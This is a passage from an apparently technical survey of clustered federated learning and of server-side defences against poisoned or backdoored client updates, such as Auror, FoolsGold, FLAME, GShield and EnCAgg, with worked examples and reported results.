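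In practice, they found that random starting points often work if the server tries several. In simulations with linear models, they counted a trial as a success if at least one of ten random starts found the right parameters. Success was more likely when the groups were further apart and when there were more clients or examples. However, trying ten starts can require ten training runs.

They then tested neural networks on groups of clients with rotated images. The MNIST clients formed four groups, with images rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and all clients took part in every round. The CIFAR-10 clients formed two groups, one with upright photographs and one with upside-down ones, and a tenth of the clients took part in each round. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

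| Dataset | Clients | Images per client | IFCA (%) | One global model (%) | Each client alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| MNIST | 2,400 | 100 | 95.1 | 88.7 | 73.7 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 34.0 |

The global model does fairly well because a large enough network can learn to recognise most pictures in any orientation, although some digits conflict, such as an upside-down 6 and a 9. IFCA adds 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points on MNIST and 3.6 on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find four clearly separate groups when it is given the number of groups but not which clients belong together.

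### HypCluster and the amount of data per cluster

HypCluster follows nearly the same steps as IFCA, with a new random sample of clients in each round. Mansour and colleagues define its goal as

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k} \sum_i a_i \min_j F_i(\theta_j)$$

where $a_i$ is client $i$'s share of all the examples. In words, they want the set of $k$ models with the lowest average loss when every client uses the one that suits it best. They argue that this is better than grouping clients by how similar their data are, because the similarity may have nothing to do with the task. A server that grouped face photographs by appearance might separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones.

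Their theory gives two conditions for models that fit the clients' training data to also fit new data. The average number of examples per client must exceed the logarithm of the number of clusters, which is easy to satisfy, and the average number of examples per cluster must exceed the model's pseudo-dimension, a measure of its complexity. For phone keyboards, they estimate hundreds of examples per user and a pseudo-dimension in the millions. With 200 examples per phone and a pseudo-dimension of 2 million, each cluster would need more than 10,000 phones. Such bounds tend to be too pessimistic for neural networks, but adding clusters still leaves each model with less data, even as it makes the model more specialised.

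The practical benefit of grouping clients this way may be small. *Motley* (2022), a benchmark of methods for adapting models to clients, found that HypCluster was only slightly more accurate than federated averaging. On three of its four datasets, HypCluster did much worse than fine-tuning, in which each client continues to train the global model on its own data. Combining the predictions of several separately trained global models worked about as well as HypCluster on three datasets.

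### When one model attracts every client

Suppose that in the three-client example, model 2 had started at −10 instead of 4. Its losses would be 50 for A, 60.5 for B and 128 for C, so all three clients would choose model 1. No client would train model 2, so it would stay at −10. Model 1 would settle at 7/3, the same compromise that federated averaging would reach. It would fit client C poorly, but C would keep choosing it because model 2 would always fit worse.

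This failure is called mode collapse. The clients' choices don't show whether they all chose one model because it suits everyone or because the alternatives are worse, but their updates would. At 7/3 the gradients are about 2.3 for A, 1.3 for B and −3.7 for C, so Sattler's splitting method would separate C from the other two.

*Motley* reports mode collapse on handwritten characters when HypCluster started from random models. Starting from models already trained with federated averaging helped, but the paper describes the problem as unsolved for large numbers of devices.

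*An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2022) introduces SR-FCA, which avoids the need for good starting models by having every client first train a model alone. The algorithm links clients whose models are closer than a threshold and forms initial clusters from the links. Each cluster then trains a shared model, using a trimmed average to limit the influence of misplaced clients. Next, the algorithm moves each client to the closest cluster and merges clusters with similar models. It repeats this refinement at most twice in the experiments.

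SR-FCA requires a distance threshold and a minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters. Clients in a cluster only need similar data, not identical distributions. In theory, SR-FCA can also separate groups that are closer together than IFCA can. If each client has 32 times as much data, the separation SR-FCA needs falls by a factor of about 32, while the separation IFCA needs can fall by only half in some cases. However, SR-FCA has a weaker error guarantee for the final models, about $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Harshvardhan and colleagues report that SR-FCA beat IFCA by around 4% on real datasets.

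For neural networks, the distance between two clients is measured by testing each client's model on the other's data. With 100 clients, this takes 9,900 tests, and each client's model has to be sent to all the others. This is feasible for a group of hospitals but hardly for phones.

### Belonging to several groups

IFCA assigns each client to only one cluster per round, even if two models fit it almost equally well. This works better for rotated digits than for a phone whose owner writes in both English and Spanish. In soft clustering, a client can belong partly to several clusters. Harshvardhan and colleagues describe a version of IFCA by Ruan and Joe-Wong (2021) in which each example on a device has a probability of belonging to each cluster. The English messages on the bilingual phone could then help train one model and the Spanish messages another.

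A simpler approach is to make the choice of model random. In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues, 2026), clients choose each model with a probability inversely proportional to its loss. In the original three-client example, A's losses are 2 and 8, so it would choose model 1 with probability 80% and model 2 with probability 20%. The client still trains only one model per round, but over many rounds it can contribute to several. Models that would otherwise go unused may also recover. With model 2 at −10, C would still choose it about 6% of the time, and each time C's training would pull the model closer to C's data.

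### Starting points and download costs in 2026

Isaksson and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. Their clients were 12 simulated base stations, each learning which of 64 radio beams would best reach a phone. The antennas can't distinguish a phone in front from one behind, so two stations can receive the same signal but need different beams. The server kept three models. In some versions, it also assigned clients to initial groups, and the clients then tested all three models only occasionally. Each row averages about 100 runs, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across them.

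| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread | Total download (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 44.3 | 1.6 | 2,070 |
| IFCA | 62.9 | 7.4 | 5,274 |
| IFCA, random initial groups | 63.9 | 5.4 | 2,084 |
| IFCA, initial groups from PACFL | 64.6 | 4.6 | 2,109 |
| IFCA, initial groups from an expert | 66.8 | 0.9 | 2,047 |
| Random choice by loss | 68.0 | 1.1 | 7,921 |
| Random choice by loss, initial groups from PACFL | 67.7 | 3.0 | 3,502 |

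IFCA performed far better than a single model here, but its results varied widely from run to run. Using groups defined by an expert removed most of this variation, which suggests that poor initialization caused it. Choosing models at random, with probabilities based on their loss, worked at least as well without an expert, though it took about 50% more rounds than IFCA.

Giving IFCA initial groups cut its downloads by about 60%. Random groups saved as much as groups from PACFL, which compares summaries of the clients' inputs, so the saving came from testing all the models less often rather than from better groups. PACFL's groups had no statistically significant effect on IFCA's accuracy.

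The number of models matters more when they are large. VGG16, for example, takes up about 550 megabytes at four bytes per weight. A client that downloads five models of this size in a round receives almost 2.8 gigabytes, though it returns only one model.

Isaksson and colleagues also tried giving each client a small private network that predicts from its inputs which model to use, so the client downloads only that model. Combined with PACFL's groups, this method reached 76.6% accuracy on handwritten characters from 191 writers, compared with 66.0% for IFCA, and clients downloaded 83% less data. On the base stations it reached only 51.6%. Stations with similar signals can need different beams, so the inputs alone aren't enough to choose the right model. IFCA probably did better there because its loss test also uses the correct answers.

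### Groups from reported losses alone

*Interaction-Aware Gaussian Weighting for Clustered Federated Learning* (Licciardi, Leo and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedGWC, which avoids the extra downloads in another way. The server starts with a single model and groups clients by the losses they report while training it. Each client sends back the loss from each local step, or eight numbers per round in most of the experiments.

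For each step, the server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the losses and gives client $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a reward for being close to the mean:

$$r_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell_i - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If three clients report losses of 1, 1 and 4, their rewards are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.51. The server averages each client's rewards over the local steps to get $\omega_i$. It then updates a table with an entry for every pair of clients $i$ and $j$ that took part in the round:

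$$P_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)P_{ij} + \alpha\,\omega_i$$

Here $\alpha$, usually 0.1, sets how quickly old rounds lose influence. Row $i$ of the table records how typical client $i$'s losses were in the rounds it shared with each other client. Once the table stops changing much, the server clusters clients whose rows are similar. It tries several numbers of clusters and leaves the clients together if none gives well-separated groups. Each new cluster trains its own model and can split again later.

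The table below gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Clients | Federated averaging | IFCA | FedGWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 53.4 |
| FEMNIST | 400 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Google Landmarks | 823 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 57.4 |
| iNaturalist | 2,714 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |

These gains are substantial on two of the datasets, but what the groups have in common is less clear. Two clients can have equally typical losses for different reasons, and a client with an unusually low loss gets the same reward as one whose loss is equally far above the mean. The score that Licciardi and colleagues devised to judge clusters doesn't clarify this, because it sorts each client's class frequencies by size before comparing them. It therefore treats a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs as identical to one with 90% dogs and 10% cats.

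FedGWC seems best at finding clients whose data are harder to learn. When half the clients had clean CIFAR-100 images and the other half had noisy ones, FedGWC separated the two groups perfectly, while IFCA put all clients in one cluster. That may have been mode collapse, or one model may have fit both kinds of image about equally well.

The method also needs the same clients to appear together in multiple rounds. When 10 of the 2,714 iNaturalist clients take part in a round, the server can fill in entries for 45 of the almost 3.7 million pairs. Even over 2,000 rounds, most pairs never appear in the same round.

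### What the server has to see

Unlike grouping by updates, IFCA can work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the updates for each model. A client could put its update in one of $k$ slots and fill the others with zeros, and secure aggregation would add up each slot across clients. The server would then not see which model the client chose, but the upload would be $k$ times as large. In the usual version of IFCA, the server can see the choice, which could reveal a user's language, for example. If only one client chooses a model in a round, the sum for that model is that client's update.

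FedGWC could also use secure aggregation to combine its model updates. Licciardi and colleagues suggest that this could protect the reported losses too, but that is doubtful because the server needs each client's own reward to fill in the table.

IFCA is also easier to use with phones that take part only once or twice. A phone can choose a model the first time it joins, as long as it has some labelled examples, and the server doesn't have to store anything about the phone. The splitting method needs comparable updates from all clients at each split, and FedGWC needs a history of losses for each client.

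## Using clusters to find faulty or hostile clients

The methods so far use clusters to decide which clients should share a model. Security researchers usually keep a single global model and use clusters to decide which clients to leave out of it. A few bad clients can do a lot of damage. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, trained a network on handwritten digits with 30 clients, some of which tried to make it read one digit as another. With three hostile clients, the model misread the chosen digit as intended 65% of the time on average, and with nine it did so 96% of the time. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, needed only two hostile clients alongside ten honest ones to make a model read 96% of 1s as 7s. (Each honest client held a single digit, so only one of them had any 1s.)

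The server can't check the clients' data, but it receives their updates, which are the only way a client can change the model. An attacker who wants the model to read 1s as 7s has to send an update that pushes the parameters somewhere honest data would not, and making that update look more honest generally weakens its effect. Faulty clients send similar updates. If a hospital's software accidentally swaps two diagnosis codes, the resulting update is of the same kind as if someone had swapped them on purpose. Clustering could pick out such updates without clean test data or knowledge of the attacker's goal.

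### Two opposite assumptions

Clustering sorts updates into groups, but to tell which group is hostile, the server also needs an assumption about how honest and hostile clients differ. Researchers have used two conflicting assumptions.

The honest-majority assumption is that most clients are honest and send broadly similar updates, so they form one large, dense cluster and attackers are outliers. The opposite assumption is that colluding attackers send more similar updates than honest clients do, because the attackers (often one person with many accounts) all push the model towards the same goal, while honest clients' updates vary with their data.

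Suppose ten clients train a model with two parameters and send updates of equal length. Six updates point in nearly the same direction, and the other four are scattered.

| Clients | Directions of their updates | Cosine similarity to closest match | If the majority is honest | If colluders are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 10°, 11°, 12°, 13°, 14°, 15° | above 0.99 | Honest | Hostile |
| G to J | 80°, 150°, 220°, 290° | 0.34 to 0.42 | Hostile | Honest |

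Changing the assumption reverses the verdict on every client. It also nearly reverses the training step, because the average of A to F points towards 12.5° and the average of G to J towards 185°. Either assumption could be right. A to F might be six clinics with similar patients and G to J four faulty clients, or A to F might be one attacker's six accounts and G to J four clinics with very different patients. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so no rule based on these updates alone can be right in both.

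### Auror and FoolsGold

Auror, the defence that Shen and colleagues proposed, assumes an honest majority. It examines the model one parameter at a time:

1. For each parameter, the server uses k-means to divide the clients into two groups by the gradient values they sent early in training.
2. If the centres of the two groups are further apart than a threshold, the server treats that parameter as indicative of an attack.
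3. For each indicative parameter, it marks the clients in any group smaller than half of the total as suspicious.
4. It removes clients that are suspicious on more than half of the indicative parameters, then retrains the model without them.

In the digit experiments, 64 parameters were indicative in one attack and 67 in another. All of them were in the final layer, which most directly influences the model's answer. Auror identified every attacker when 10% to 30% of clients were hostile, both on the digits and on German traffic signs. The retrained models were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than models trained without an attack. Without the defence, the digit model's accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points when 30% of clients were hostile.

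Auror requires attackers to make up less than half of the clients. If there are very few attackers, they may not shift any parameter enough for the server to notice, although they also do less harm. The right distance threshold depends on the data. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs, but a server that has never seen the clients' data would have to find such a value some other way.

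FoolsGold, the 2018 defence by Fung and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far to get a history $H_i$, since colluders' individual updates may differ by chance while their sums still point the same way. It then finds each client's closest match:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

The client's weight starts at $1 - v_i$, and the server adjusts it in three ways. First, if a client resembles another client that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server discounts that resemblance, to protect honest clients that look a little like an attacker. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Finally, it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that an attacker can't make up for low weights by adding accounts. If the ten updates in the example were the clients' first, A to F would get a weight of 0 and G to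 J a weight of 1.

FoolsGold sets no limit on the share of attackers. Fung and colleagues tested it with 990 hostile accounts and 10 honest clients, and FoolsGold still stopped the model from learning to read 1s as 7s. In another test, they varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. Most of these experiments compared only the updates from the current round, without the history. A separate test showed that the history helps when updates are especially noisy.

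The method needs at least one honest client with examples of every class. It also does little against a lone attacker, who has no close match among the other clients, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of outliers. An attacker who knows the rule and controls enough accounts can evade the method. In one setting, Fung and colleagues estimated that this would take at least ten accounts for every honest client holding the targeted class, compared with just over one if the server had no defence.

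### Keeping the largest group

In 2020 Sattler and colleagues used their splitting method to detect misbehaving clients. The server splits the clients as before, but it keeps only the largest group and treats everyone else as hostile. This reliably removed misbehaving clients in their experiments. The rule requires the honest clients to form the largest group, and it also removes any smaller honest group. In the earlier example of 15 clients with one kind of data and 5 with another, the server would discard the 5.

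Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined clustering with two other defences against backdoors. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients' models and applies HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that sets its own radius. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server discards every client outside it.
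2. It finds the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shrinks any longer update to that length. This is called clipping. If most clients are honest, the median can't exceed the length of the longest honest update.
3. It averages the remaining models with equal weights, because a client could lie about its number of examples.
4. It adds random noise to the global model, in proportion to the median length, to drown out any backdoor that is left.

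Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but it makes the model less accurate. Filtering and clipping reduce the amount of noise needed. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on traffic from internet-connected devices, with 40 hostile clients out of 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that cut accuracy to 54%. After filtering, a tenth of that noise was enough, but accuracy was still only 80.5%. With both filtering and clipping, the same small amount of noise removed the backdoor and left accuracy at 100%.

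They also compared FLAME with earlier defences on three datasets. Each cell below gives the percentage of trigger inputs on which the backdoor worked, followed by the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Defence | Word prediction (Reddit) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Auror | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
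| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

(Predicting the next word is hard, and accuracy on Reddit was only 22.7% even without an attack.)

Auror failed on all three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues argue that two groups are too few when attackers behave in several different ways, because some attackers can end up grouped with honest clients. FoolsGold worked on the Reddit data, where each client holds different users' messages, but failed on the photographs, which the researchers had divided among clients at random. Honest clients with such similar data can look like colluders. Fung and colleagues had found that their method, FoolsGold, worked even when clients' data overlapped completely, but they used different attacks and models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

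FLAME sometimes succeeds because of its clipping and noise rather than its clustering. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were hostile and adapted to the clustering filter. On its own, the filter discarded about 80 of the 120 honest clients and none of the attackers, and the backdoor worked every time. With clipping and noise added, the filter still caught only about 6% of the attackers, but the backdoor no longer worked. When the photographs were very unevenly distributed among clients, the filter also missed attackers, but the full defence still removed the backdoor. The mathematical argument for the noise level covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

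### DeepSight and FLDetector

Two defences from 2022 look for more specific signs of an attack than distance from the majority. DeepSight, by Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, tries not to discard honest clients just because their data are unusual. The server uses the final layer of each update to estimate how varied the client's training labels were, on the premise that a backdoor tends to leave signs of unusually uniform labels. It also clusters the clients by their final layers and their models' outputs on random inputs.

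If enough members of a cluster look suspicious, the server removes the whole cluster, then clips the remaining updates. A client with unusual data can therefore stay if its labels seem varied enough. The DeepSight paper reports that the method blocked the tested backdoors with little loss of accuracy, assuming that fewer than half of the clients were hostile. An honest client that holds only one or two classes might still look suspicious because its labels vary little.

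FLDetector, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, compares each client with its own past. The server predicts client $i$'s next gradient from its previous one and the change in the global model:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{H}_t$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature, which the server computes from recent changes in the global model and its updates. The further a client's actual gradients are from these predictions over several rounds, the higher its suspicion score. The server then tests whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it uses k-means to split the clients into two groups by score and removes the group with the higher average. In experiments on three datasets, FLDetector accurately identified clients that sent manipulated updates.

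The rule doesn't depend on which group is larger, so it doesn't explicitly require a majority. It can also be less likely to flag unusual honest clients. In the example with 15 and 5 clients, each minority client's gradient is $w - 4$. If the model moves from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.2$, the gradient should change from −3 to −2.8, and the client does send −2.8. This is far from the majority's gradient but consistent with the client's own past gradients.

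FLDetector may miss a client that trains faithfully on wrong labels, such as a hospital that has always swapped two diagnosis codes, because its updates would also be consistent from round to round. The method needs several recent updates from each client, so it suits hospitals and banks better than phones.

### What an honest majority requires

Most defences against hostile clients, including FLAME, work only if most clients are honest, as Decouchant, Picek and colleagues point out in their work on a defence for hostile majorities. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of attackers from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME stopped working once attackers made up more than half of the clients. The attackers can then form the majority cluster, and the filter discards honest clients instead.

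Honest clients must also be the majority in each round, because FLAME evaluates every round separately. Suppose 30% of a large population is hostile and the server picks ten clients at random each round. Attackers would then be the majority in about 47 of every 1,000 rounds. With 100 clients per round, the risk is negligible. FLAME's own test with changing participants didn't cover this problem, because it used 25 hostile clients in a population of 100 and at least 60 participants per round, so attackers could never make up more than 42% of a round.

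Whether an honest majority is realistic depends on who can join. In an open phone app, one person might be able to register many accounts, so most accounts could be hostile even if most people are honest. Hospitals in a consortium know each other, so a hostile majority is less likely. But with four hospitals, FLAME's majority cluster needs at least three members. If one hospital sends very different updates from the other three, the server discards those updates, whatever the reason for the difference.

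A server that can't assume most clients are honest needs another basis for trust, such as a small clean dataset of its own for checking updates. *FLANDERS*, by Gabrielli, Tolomei and colleagues, instead treats the models that clients send over successive rounds as a time series and looks for anomalies. It is designed to work even when attackers far outnumber honest clients. Two recent clustering methods rely on trusted opening rounds and on trusted clients.

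### GShield and its opening rounds

*GSHIELD* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that nobody attacks during the opening rounds of training, called safe rounds. During these rounds, the server learns what normal updates look like. It computes the cosine similarities between the clients' final-layer gradients and uses k-means to divide the clients into two clusters. It keeps the larger, denser cluster and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within it. At the end of the safe rounds, the server averages these figures to get a baseline mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

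In every later round, it gives each client a similarity score $s_i$ and measures how far this is from the baseline:

$$d_i = \frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

The server leaves out any client whose $d_i$ is above a set limit. For example, if the baseline mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the limit is 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8. It therefore rejects clients that are unusually similar to the others as well as those that are unusually different. In this way GShield draws on both assumptions, though its baseline still comes from the dominant cluster.

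The experiments used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were hostile and tried to make the model misclassify one class as another. The table shows the percentage of examples from the targeted class that the model still classified correctly, after five safe rounds. The first two datasets contain network traffic and the other two contain images.

| Dataset | FLAME, 5% hostile | GShield, 5% hostile | FLAME, 25% hostile | GShield, 25% hostile |
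|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 36.2 | 79.5 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 95.6 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST digits | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

The advantage over FLAME is large on the traffic datasets when 25% of clients are hostile, but small on the images when 5% are. The paper's headline claim, an improvement of 43% to 65%, matches only one row of results, for CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% hostile clients and five safe rounds, although the text attributes the figures to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The figures are also percentage points. Longer safe periods didn't reliably help. On CIC-Darknet2020 with 25% hostile clients, the model classified 76.8% of the targeted class correctly after five safe rounds but only 62.3% after fifteen.

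GShield's server has to know that the opening rounds are free of attacks, although Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attackers. Their experiments guaranteed safe opening rounds by introducing hostile clients only afterwards. If attackers were present from the start, their updates could become part of the baseline. The baseline also stays fixed after the safe rounds, even though honest updates change as the model improves. The researchers plan to let it adapt in future versions, which would make GShield more suitable for long training runs but would also let an attacker try to shift the baseline gradually.

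### EnCAgg and its known honest clients

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on at least two clients that the server knows to be honest, instead of an honest majority. These clients help the server decide which cluster to keep and how close together honest updates should be. A hospital consortium might be able to vet two members, but vetting anonymous phones would be much harder.

The method also tries to recover honest updates that clustering has wrongly rejected. DBSCAN labels isolated updates as noise, and an honest client with unusual data can easily end up there. EnCAgg gives these updates a second chance:

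1. The server reduces each gradient to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the clients' gradients vary most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and picks a fairly short one as the radius for DBSCAN. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the default setting picks the second shortest.
3. It runs DBSCAN and keeps the cluster that contains the known pair whose distance set the radius. If both are noise, it keeps the cluster nearest to them. It discards the other clusters, along with any members of the chosen cluster that are too far from every known honest client, but holds on to the noise points for now.
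4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster.
5. The server runs DBSCAN again with the artificial points included. It then averages the original gradients of the real clients that are now in the honest cluster.

The artificial points can connect isolated honest updates to the cluster. Suppose the radius is 1 and an honest update lies 1.8 from the edge of the cluster. An artificial point halfway between them is 0.9 from each, so it can connect them if it has enough neighbours. It could also connect a hostile update at that distance. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because hostile updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other.

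EnCAgg was tested with 10% and 60% of clients hostile. These percentages were upper limits, because hostile clients could behave honestly in some rounds. The table gives the range of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, across three kinds of attack meant to make the model worse. FLGuardian is a clustering defence that assumes an honest majority, and FLTrust checks updates against one that the server computes from its own clean data.

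| Method | No attack | 10% hostile | 60% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1–43.3 | 5.7–16.8 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.0–80.4 | 9.1–16.6 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 53.4–80.1 | 19.0–79.4 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 80.6–81.9 | 80.4–81.5 |

With 10% hostile clients, FLGuardian did almost as well as EnCAgg. With 60%, FLGuardian's performance collapsed, as expected from its assumption that most clients are honest, while EnCAgg lost almost no accuracy. On a news recommendation task with 50 clients, EnCAgg's area under the ROC curve (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) fell only from 65.3 to 62.3 as the share of hostile clients rose from 5% to 80%. In another test, where 60% of clients were hostile and the attackers knew the method, EnCAgg's accuracy fell to 94.7%, compared with 76.1% or less for the other defences.

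Recovering honest updates seems to contribute little to these results. On the news task with 10% hostile clients, performance fell by only about 0.1 points when Zhang and colleagues removed the artificial points. It fell by about 0.7 when they clustered the full gradients instead of the two-number summaries, and by about 1.3 when they made both changes. They didn't test a version without the known honest clients, which probably matter much more. When 60% of clients are hostile, the server can't use cluster size to decide which cluster to keep.

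## Comparing what client models do instead of their parameters

Most of the methods so far compare the parameters of clients' models, or the changes in them. But the people running the training care about what the models do, and parameters can be a poor guide to that. Suppose a network has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and turns an input $x$ into $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$. The settings $(u, v) = (2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ both give $6x$ for any positive $x$, although they are about 4.5 apart. The settings $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ are only 1 apart, but their outputs have opposite signs for positive $x$. Large networks have many more equivalent settings. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs.

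Clients start each round from the same model, so honest clients are unlikely to end up with such different versions of the same network. But in a network with millions of parameters, a few changes in the final layer can change the model's predictions for one class while barely affecting the distance between two updates. A hostile client can also choose its parameters freely. The server can instead run each client's model on a probe set, a collection of examples held by the server, and compare the results. The clustering method FLIS works this way.

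### Same accuracy, different mistakes

A model's accuracy on the probe set doesn't show which examples it gets wrong. Suppose the probe set has four examples, and the server records 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Model A's results are (1, 1, 0, 0) and model B's are (0, 0, 1, 1). Both are 50% accurate, but they have no mistakes in common. If the first two examples are X-rays from an old scanner and the last two are from a new one, A's client may have few images from old scanners and B's client few from new ones.

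Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Behavioural Planes*, use such lists of errors to follow clients through training. In each round, the server runs every client's model on a labelled probe set of $n$ examples and records the difference between each output and the right answer:

$$E_k = \big(f(\theta_k, x_1) - y_1,\; \dots,\; f(\theta_k, x_n) - y_n\big)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of client $k$'s model. The server then uses principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers, keeping the directions in which the lists vary most. These two numbers are the client's position on the error plane, where the origin represents a model with no errors.

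Models A and B would each lie 1.4 from the origin and 2 from each other. Distance from the origin therefore shows how large a model's errors are, and direction partly shows which examples they fall on. The reduction loses nothing for these two models, but with 250 examples and several clients, it can place two models with different errors close together.

### Counterfactual explanations

Models can also give the same answers for different reasons. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change a model's answer. If a model classifies a patient as not diabetic, the explanation might be that it would have answered differently if the patient's body mass index had been 31 instead of 28. For an input $x$, it is the solution of

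$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\theta, x') \neq f(\theta, x)$$

The solution lies just across the model's decision boundary, so it shows where the nearest part of the boundary is. Suppose clients P, Q and R have models that classify inputs with two features, and the probe set contains only the input (1, 2). All three models put it in class 0, but they have different rules for class 1:

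| Client | Rule for class 1 | Counterfactual for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P | First feature is at least 3 | (3, 2) |
| Q | Second feature is at least 3 | (1, 3) |
| R | First feature is at least 3.5 | (3.5, 2) |

The models' counterfactuals show that P and R use one feature and Q uses the other, though all three would look the same in the error plane.

Searching for the nearest counterfactual to every example would be slow, so each client trains a second network, called a generator, to produce them. The generator learns to make small, realistic changes to an example that lead to a different answer. The client sends both networks to the server. In the federated experiments, at least 99.9% of the generator's counterfactuals had the intended class. Training it alongside the main model changed accuracy by less than one percentage point: accuracy was 74.7% with the generator and 74.2% without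 it on diabetes data, 98.4% and 97.7% on breast cancer data, and 99.8% and 99.9% on synthetic data.

Because the generator learns what realistic data look like on its client, its counterfactuals also reflect the client's data. When Fenoglio and colleagues trained the generator further on single clients, its counterfactuals moved much closer to those clients' examples, by up to 70% on the synthetic data. This helps distinguish clients with different data. But two models with the same decision boundary can then have different counterfactuals, so the comparison doesn't measure only how the models make decisions.

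### The counterfactual plane and the clients' paths

The server generates counterfactuals for the whole probe set with each client's networks, then compares the results for every pair of clients. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. With a single probe example, this is just the distance between two counterfactuals:

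| Client | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Q | 2.24 | 0 | 2.69 | 1.64 |
| R | 0.50 | 2.69 | 0 | 1.06 |

Each client has a row of distances to all the others. The server uses t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep near neighbours together, to turn these rows into positions on a second plane, the counterfactual plane. P and R should therefore appear close to each other.

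Repeating this every round gives each client a path across both planes. As training converges, the paths of honest clients should move closer together, so a path that stays far from the others may indicate a problem.

### From positions to weights

The server can also use these comparisons to decide how much each client counts in the average. Fenoglio and colleagues call this method Federated Behavioural Shields. It gives each client one score for its errors and one for its counterfactuals:

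$$s^{\text{error}}_k = 1 - \min(\lVert e_k \rVert, 1), \qquad s^{\text{cf}}_k = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i l_{ki}}$$

Here $e_k$ is the client's position on the error plane, $l_{ki}$ is the distance between the counterfactuals of clients $k$ and $i$, and $K$ is the number of clients. The server multiplies the two scores and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$s_k = \frac{s^{\text{error}}_k\, s^{\text{cf}}_k}{\sum_i s^{\text{error}}_i\, s^{\text{cf}}_i}, \qquad w_{t+1} = \sum_k s_k\, w^k_{t+1}$$

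The weight $s_k$ replaces the client's share of the training examples. If P, Q and R have equal error scores, their weights are 41%, 23% and 36%. If Q's model is more accurate, with an error score of 0.9 against 0.6 for the others, the weights become 37%, 31% and 32%.

Q gets less weight because it differs from the other models, even if its client is an honest hospital with unusual patients. The counterfactual score therefore favours the most common behaviour, much like defences that assume an honest majority. The error score can partly correct for this, but it depends on the scale of the plane. Any client more than 1 from the origin scores zero, which would exclude both model A and model B, and the formula doesn't specify how to scale the errors.

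The server averages each client's weight over the last 30 rounds and excludes a client if its score falls almost to zero. Averaging protects honest clients from an occasional bad round, but it could also help an attacker with a good record. If a client's weight has been 0.20 for 29 rounds and then falls to 0.05, its average is still 0.195. In the experiments, averaging raised mean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.8% on the breast cancer data and from 72.1% to 72.4% on the diabetes data.

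### Clusters and attackers on the planes

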